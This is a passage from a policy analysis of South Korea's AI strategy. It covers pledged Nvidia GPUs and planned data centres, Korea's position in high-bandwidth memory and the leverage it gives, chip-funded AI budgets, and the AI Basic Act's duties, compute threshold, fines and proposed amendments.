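The centre is a small part of what South Korea hopes to build. On 31 October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) announced that the Korean government and several large companies would buy and install more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each get 50,000, and Naver Cloud would get 60,000.

Bae, the science minister, says that the state will buy 35,000 of its 50,000 GPUs directly and obtain the other 15,000 through the national centre (Nam, 2026, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*). By November 2026 the state had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s. CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026) reports that the first 10,000, paid for from the 2025 budget, were already in use. Bae expects the rest by early 2027, but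 the national centre does not open until 2028. His date therefore probably applies to the direct purchases, or else some of the centre's GPUs will go first to Samsung SDS.

Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November cast some doubt on the rest. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals had been "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". The science ministry met Nvidia the next day, and Bae said the company had reconfirmed all 260,000 GPUs. The meeting was reassuring, but it did not turn any verbal promise into a written contract, and an industry official told Nam that buyers may need to check what they actually have. Nvidia also agreed to keep connecting Korean AI chips to its platform through NVLink, its high-speed link between processors, which would make Korean chips easier to use, but only alongside Nvidia's equipment.

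In July 2026 South Korea announced private investments of $919 billion in data centres, with 8.4 gigawatts of capacity planned by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, Kan and colleagues report. The 2035 capacity would be 230 times that planned for the national centre. In the first phase, SK Group is to build 5 gigawatts, the energy and retail group GS 2.4 gigawatts and Naver 1 gigawatt. SK alone is responsible for the 10 gigawatts of the second phase. Kan and colleagues have found three active sites, which would together provide 4.4 gigawatts. They consider the timetable aggressive but achievable because regulation is favourable and the president supports it.

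| Capacity | Due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State GPUs equal to about 21,000 B200s | 2026 | Secured, at least 10,000 in use |
| Rest of the state's 50,000 GPUs | From early 2027 | Pledged by Nvidia, partly for the national centre |
| National centre, first 15,000 GPUs | 2028 | Under construction |
| 210,000 GPUs for four companies | Varies | Pledged by Nvidia |
| 4.4 gigawatts at three private sites | 2029 | Sites active |
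| Another 4 gigawatts | 2029 | Announced |
| A further 10 gigawatts | 2035 | Announced |

The rows overlap, since the centre's GPUs count towards the state's 50,000 and the companies will put many of theirs in the new private sites.

Much of the private capacity will not serve Korean models. Kan and colleagues expect the owners to sell a large part of it to Anthropic or OpenAI. Samsung and SK already have links with OpenAI, having joined Stargate, its programme for building data centres, in October 2025 (OpenAI 2025). Naver is expanding its site in Sejong at a cost of $10 billion, of which the Canadian investor Brookfield will provide up to $9 billion and Nvidia $1 billion. The companies' release, AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory*, promises access for developers from both South Korea and the United States. Nvidia paid its $1 billion on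 6 November by buying 4.13 percent of Naver.

Kan and colleagues nevertheless see a benefit for sovereign AI, because South Korea could move this capacity to its own models if it had to. That may be true in an emergency, but in ordinary times a data centre that an American lab has rented for years is no more available to Korean teams for being in South Korea, even though the country supplies its electricity.

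### How high-bandwidth memory works

A processor can only calculate with data that has reached it, so slow memory limits how fast an AI model runs. A model with 32 billion weights, the size of Naver's main entry in the competition, fills 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The processor has to read all the weights to produce one token. A modern GPU can do the arithmetic, roughly 64 billion operations, in a few hundredths of a millisecond. But an ordinary server memory module delivers about 50 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights from one would take more than a second, and the GPU would be idle for nearly all of that time.

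HBM shortens the wait by moving data over many more connections at once. One stack of HBM4, the newest generation in mass production, has 2,048 of them. Samsung's version carries 11.7 gigabits a second on each (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*), or about 3 terabytes a second in total. Reading the 64 gigabytes at that rate takes 21 milliseconds, or less than three with eight stacks around the GPU. That is still much longer than the arithmetic takes. Operators therefore answer many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for each user. But every conversation also adds its own data for the GPU to fetch, which is why faster memory is worth a lot of money.

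To make a stack, the manufacturer starts with ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers. It etches thousands of tiny holes through each chip, fills them with copper, and grinds the chip until it is thinner than a hair. It then stacks 8, 12 or 16 of these chips and bonds them so that the copper forms continuous vertical wires. A chip at the bottom, called the base die, manages the flow of data between the memory and the GPU. The finished stack sits millimetres from the GPU on a shared piece of silicon, because an ordinary circuit board has no room for so many wires.

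HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer of a 12-layer stack had a 97 percent chance of being good, only about 69 percent of the stacks would work. A company also has to be good at DRAM before it can attempt HBM, since both come from the same production lines (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). The buyer then has to approve the product. SK Hynix, the most experienced manufacturer, had trouble with the timing of data signals in its HBM4, which delayed customer approval and pushed full production back to the third quarter of 2026. Samsung took a risk by using a newer DRAM process than its rivals, and began shipping in February.

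Only three companies make HBM in significant quantities. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives these shares of revenue, in percent:

| Company | Q2 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 64 | 58 | 50 |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 15 | 21 | 33 |
| Micron (United States) | 21 | 21 | 18 |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein based this on exports from the regions where the two companies have their factories. Its growth rates imply that they were almost level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had SK Hynix far ahead, so at least one of the two methods is quite inaccurate. Counterpoint expects Samsung to lead in 2027. The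 order matters little for South Korea as a whole, because the two companies together have about four-fifths of the market either way.

### Whether memory gives South Korea leverage

If Nvidia cannot ship a GPU without HBM, South Korea could seemingly trade HBM for GPUs. Micron is far too small to replace both Korean suppliers. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory company, had 9 percent of the DRAM market in the third quarter but is not a significant HBM supplier. A Counterpoint analyst says in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) that memory buyers now care more about securing supply than about price.

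Memory and GPU deals also tend to be announced together. Nvidia formally announced its collaboration with Samsung on HBM4 memory alongside its 2025 GPU pledge, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia to Supply Over 250,000 GPUs to Korea*. In June 2026, Nvidia reached further agreements with SK Group and others (The Business Times' *Nvidia clinches deals with South Korean giants include SK Group* (2026)). SK Telecom's planned 2-gigawatt data centre is to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems with memory from its sister company SK Hynix.

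This does not show that supplying memory has secured better access to GPUs. Evidence of that would be a deal in which Nvidia promised a Korean buyer more GPUs than it would otherwise have received, or earlier delivery, in return for memory. Kan and colleagues note that SK Telecom disclosed no preferential allocation or guaranteed volumes in its announcement. They think closer ties should still help South Korea plan for and install the latest GPUs. They also believe Nvidia has probably obtained favourable HBM prices and large supply commitments for 2027. If so, SK Hynix's shareholders are paying for the relationship, and the discounts may be using up the country's leverage.

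The government would find it hard to use memory as a threat, because it does not own the memory. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). To divert supply, the government would have to make a private company break its contracts. The two Korean manufacturers are also rivals. When SK Hynix was late with HBM4, Nvidia could turn to Samsung. A customer that can choose between them has more bargaining power than their combined market share suggests.

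The US government has stronger means of pressure. Korean memory factories use American equipment, and the US government used this as the basis for restricting the sale of HBM to China in December 2024, including HBM made in South Korea. It could respond to a Korean embargo with tariffs or limits on equipment, and South Korea depends on the United States for its defence. An embargo would also reduce South Korea's largest export. SK Hynix alone had revenue of more than 100 trillion won in the third quarter, and 80 percent of that was operating profit.

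HBM is therefore more useful to South Korea for deterring an American cut-off than for coercing the United States. Before cutting off South Korea's GPUs, the American government would have to weigh the risk to its own memory supply, which probably makes a cut-off less likely. HBM offers less protection for access to American models, since Washington can withhold a model without interrupting any shipment of chips.

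### Paying for AI with memory

The income from memory chips is a surer advantage. The 2027 budget proposal forecast total revenue of 880.8 trillion won, more than 200 trillion above 2026, largely because the chip boom has raised corporate and income tax receipts (Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*). It set aside 21.3 trillion won, almost double the 2026 amount, for semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI" (AI for robots and other machines).

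The budget also creates a Future Response Fund of 162.3 trillion won, mostly paid for by extra tax from the chip boom (Stan, 2026, *South Korea will nearly double AI spending to $16B*). The 21.3 trillion won and the separate money for the frontier programme together equal only about 16 percent of the fund, so the state can afford its AI plans if the boom lasts. The fund also has other uses, including education, young people and the regions, and opposition lawmakers protested against it.

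HBM brings in a minority of this income. Bernstein estimates that the two companies earned $16.3 billion from HBM in the third quarter. That is roughly an eighth of their total DRAM revenue, which was about $128 billion by the figures in 박 (2026), *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. HBM may contribute mainly by raising the price of ordinary memory, which became scarce and much more expensive as manufacturers moved production lines to HBM. HBM prices have lagged behind, although Counterpoint expects them to rise sharply in 2027, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*.

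South Korea pays back some of what it earns from memory chips when it buys GPUs that contain them. The state budgeted 1.46 trillion won for 10,000 GPUs in 2025 and 3.85 trillion won for the frontier programme's 10,000 in 2027. The later GPUs probably cost more mainly because they are a newer and much faster model, but each also contains more memory.

The boom depends on rising prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was more than four times that of a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4 percent. About half of all purchases are now covered by price ceilings in long-term contracts, and makers of phones and computers are struggling to pay more. The research firm TrendForce still expects DRAM prices, including HBM, to rise by 15 to 20 percent in the last quarter of 2026. But memory has always been a cyclical business, and prices could fall before the data-centre plan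 ends in 2035.

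## The AI Basic Act: promotion and regulation in one law

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, it merged 19 bills and had overwhelming support from both sides of parliament. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the Washington think tank ITIF calls South Korea the first country to combine a national AI strategy, an industrial policy and regulation in one statute.

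The regulation follows the EU's AI Act in a milder form. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes this to the science ministry, which wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and to citizens' groups and progressive lawmakers, who wanted strong safeguards. The government has since given growth higher priority, and much of the dispute over the Act is about how far the ministry has softened it.

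### Support for the industry

Judging by the headings in the Ministry of Science and ICT's official list (2026), seventeen of the Act's articles deal with developing AI technology and industry, and only six with companies' duties. The Act lets the state support research, training data, start-ups, small companies, regional clusters and data centres. It also provides for an AI safety institute, a presidential committee on AI strategy and a national AI plan. The first plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), covers 2026 to 2028, and its 12 areas include computing power and AI models.

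Very little of the sovereign AI programme depends on these articles. The ministry launched the national competition seven months before the Act took effect and announced the first round's results a week before. The money comes from the ministry's annual budget. SK Telecom, for example, credits a grant from the National IT Industry Promotion Agency in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). The frontier programme likewise depends on the 2027 budget. Even the committee began work under an earlier regulation, in September 2025, and the enforcement decree recognised it as the Act's committee, as Digital Policy Alert notes. The model programmes are now part of a plan that the law requires, but this does not guarantee them funding.

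The Act also has an article on data centres, but a separate special act gives them more specific help. In November 2026 the ministry set out rules that would exempt some AI data centres from a power-grid impact assessment, according to *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026). To qualify, a centre must be outside the Seoul region and have no more than 50 megawatts of contracted power. The national AI computing centre will start below that limit, but the large private sites are far above it.

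Parliament passed a first set of amendments on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect. The law firm Shin & Kim describes them in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, and a new scheme confirms which products qualify. This could bring the competition's models some of the customers they need. The amendments also provide for people who have difficulty using AI, a group that the draft decree extended to jobseekers, farmers and others with little access to expensive services.

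### Duties, representatives and fines

The Act covers companies that develop AI and companies that build products on someone else's AI, such as an online shop whose chatbot runs on a rented model. The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook writes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that a company is not automatically covered just because its staff use AI to summarise documents.

Companies must tell users in advance when a product is based on generative AI, and they must label its output. A machine-readable mark is enough for most output, but sounds, images and videos that could pass for real need a clearer notice. Lee mentions exceptions when the use of AI is obvious and for purely internal work.

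Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and that operate in certain areas. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, transport, hiring, loans, student assessment and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. The government can add others by decree. A company must check before launch whether its product is high-impact, and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must tell users, manage the risks, explain results as far as technically possible, provide for human oversight and keep records. It must also make an effort to assess the effect on basic rights beforehand, though the assessment itself is not mandatory.

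Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative. The requirement applies to companies that meet any one of three thresholds, according to the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department: total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million Korean users a day. The representative files safety reports and requests for confirmation, and its violations legally count as the company's own, according to Chambers.

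The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a company that fails to give advance notice, fails to appoint a representative or disobeys an order to stop or correct a violation. It can therefore fine a company for neglecting its high-impact duties only after the company has ignored an order. For a foreign provider with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of that revenue.

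The ministry has also put off most investigations and fines until at least January 2027, and runs a support desk to help companies comply. According to an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, official documents describe the aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The duties have still applied since January 2026, whereas the EU has postponed many of its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027.

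### The compute threshold and Korean models

The Act places separate safety duties on developers of very large models, who must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the ministry. According to Cooley (2026), the decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations performed in training. To be covered, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk to safety or basic rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

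A common formula gives a rough estimate of a model's training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition that process the token, and about four more go to working out how to adjust the parameter. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, but each token passes through only part of the model, so 33 billion are active at a time. The company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. Six times 33 billion times 10 trillion is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 2 percent of the threshold. SK Telecom's own compute budget, based on 1,024 Nvidia H200 GPUs running for 75 days, was slightly higher at 2.5 × 10²⁴. Its successor, A.X K2, has more parameters in total but the same number of active ones, and needed only 8.5 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical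 Report* (2026).

The frontier programme's 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs could do far more. If each can perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and training achieves 30 percent of that, together they would perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

| | Training compute (FLOPs) | Share of threshold | Time on 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7% | 1.6 days |
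| A.X K1 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2% | 1.9 days |
| Threshold in the decree | 10²⁶ | 100% | 96 days |

The 30 percent is a guess, but SK Telecom's experience suggests it is reasonable. The company planned on about 39 percent of the H200's rated speed for A.X K1, and its figures for A.X K2 imply about 24 percent on B200s. Reaching the threshold would take 74 days at the first rate and 121 days at the second.

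The frontier model may not cross the threshold even if its developers have enough computing power. A model with A.X K1's 33 billion active parameters would need about 500 trillion tokens to reach it, and SK Telecom's entire pool of candidate data for A.X K2 was 16.2 trillion tokens. The developers would have to build a much larger model, reuse their data many times or do a great deal of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would probably count towards the threshold, because the Act refers to the cumulative compute used for learning.

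For now, the safety duties are unlikely to apply to any Korean model. A.X K1 is below even the comparable EU threshold, which is a tenth of Korea's. The largest American models probably exceed the Korean threshold, so in practice the rule applies to foreign companies, although it makes no distinction by nationality.

### Objections from Korean companies

Start-ups complain about vague definitions and the cost of compliance. Some of that cost is the same for every company, since even a small one has to find out whether its product is high-impact. In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, asked for 19 changes to the law. It objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for customers, according to 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*.

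Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, worries about the opposite reading. The Act's duties fall on companies that "provide" AI, so a bank that screens loan applicants with its own model could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and owes applicants no notice. Kang says the wording allows this reading, not that it is correct, as 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang also finds it unclear whether the high-impact category includes automated investing or setting insurance premiums, and how much influence an AI score must have when an employee makes the final decision.

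Business groups and Kang disagree about what the law already covers, which supports the complaint that it is vague. Exempting all internal AI would free companies from pointless duties when they use AI to summarise documents, but it would also free the bank from duties to people whose loans depend on its model. It would be better to exempt only systems that affect no one outside the company.

*South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised flexible enforcement. The ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and has offered companies consulting and financial support. Companies had little time to study the final rules because the president signed the decree the day before it took effect. The Stimson Center's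 *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judges that the government's preparations in 2025 were insufficient.

### Protection for affected people

Civil-society groups object that the Act gives people too little protection against AI that others use on them. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) shows that the Act has no list of banned practices, whereas the EU prohibits practices such as social scoring and the use of emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

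Park, whose research received funding from the ministry, argues that the ministry's rules weakened this protection further. The Act distinguishes users from "affected persons", such as a loan applicant whom a bank assesses with AI. Park says the ministry shifted the focus from affected persons to users, and counted businesses that deploy AI as users. A developer would then have to protect the bank, even though the bank may have far more control over how it uses the system, and the applicant would have less protection.

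Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service, speaking at the same seminar as Kang, said the Act also does not deal adequately with redress or with how developers and operators should share liability. Because an AI agent may take many steps in a short time, Jeong wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also warned against adding rules before assessing their costs.

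The government's answer to these concerns has been quite general. Ha Jung-woo, a former Naver executive who is now vice-chair of the strategy committee, promised in November to make AI legislation more consistent, so that companies can predict it and the public can feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*). Consistency would help companies more directly than loan applicants, who would also need a right to know about the AI and to challenge its result.

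### Trade friction with the United States

American trade groups share some of the Korean companies' complaints. CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that the term "AI business" was too broad and that the decree should set separate duties for those who build a system and those who put it into a service. It also wanted "user" to mean the final customer. These points are close to Park's criticism, though CCIA's main concern was legal uncertainty for companies.

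ITIF praises the Act's attempt to combine strategy, promotion and regulation, but criticises its "blunt regulatory mandates" and the thresholds for foreign companies. The revenue test can be criticised because it is based on total revenue, so a large company could need a representative even if it earns little from AI in South Korea. But the cost should be modest for a company of that size, and the ministry can already reach Korean companies directly.

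American officials have also opposed this type of law in general. Park notes that Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's approach as excessive at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the Korean Act is a lighter version of that approach. The ministry can reply that its fines are tiny and on hold, and that a Korean frontier model above the threshold would face the same safety duties. The second argument will be more convincing if the frontier programme produces such a model.

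### Amendments

A month after the Act took effect, the national AI plan called for amendments. Lawmakers then filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, which 안 (2026) describes in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Some would relax the rules, including one that would drop the labelling duty where AI only corrects colours or creates a background. Another would state in law that developers may train AI on non-personal data, which would help the model programmes.

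Other bills would add duties. Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party wants the state to designate and supervise models that could threaten national security or public safety. A bill from Kim Hyun of the ruling Democratic Party would require companies to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance. Another, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party, would extend the high-impact category to systems that assign workers their jobs and tasks.

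On 6 November the strategy committee decided that ministries should amend the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. Defence and national security are the exception because the Act does not cover them. The government therefore plans a separate law for them, which could matter to Naver and others that hope to sell models to the military.

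ZDNet Korea reported on 16 November that the government would revise the Act to support business innovation. Clearer definitions could satisfy both companies and critics like Kang, but lighter duties would widen the gaps that Park and civil-society groups complain about. Unless the ministry extends the grace period, it could begin investigations and fines on 22 January 2027. Parliament may not have decided by then whether the bank in Kang's example has to tell its applicants anything.
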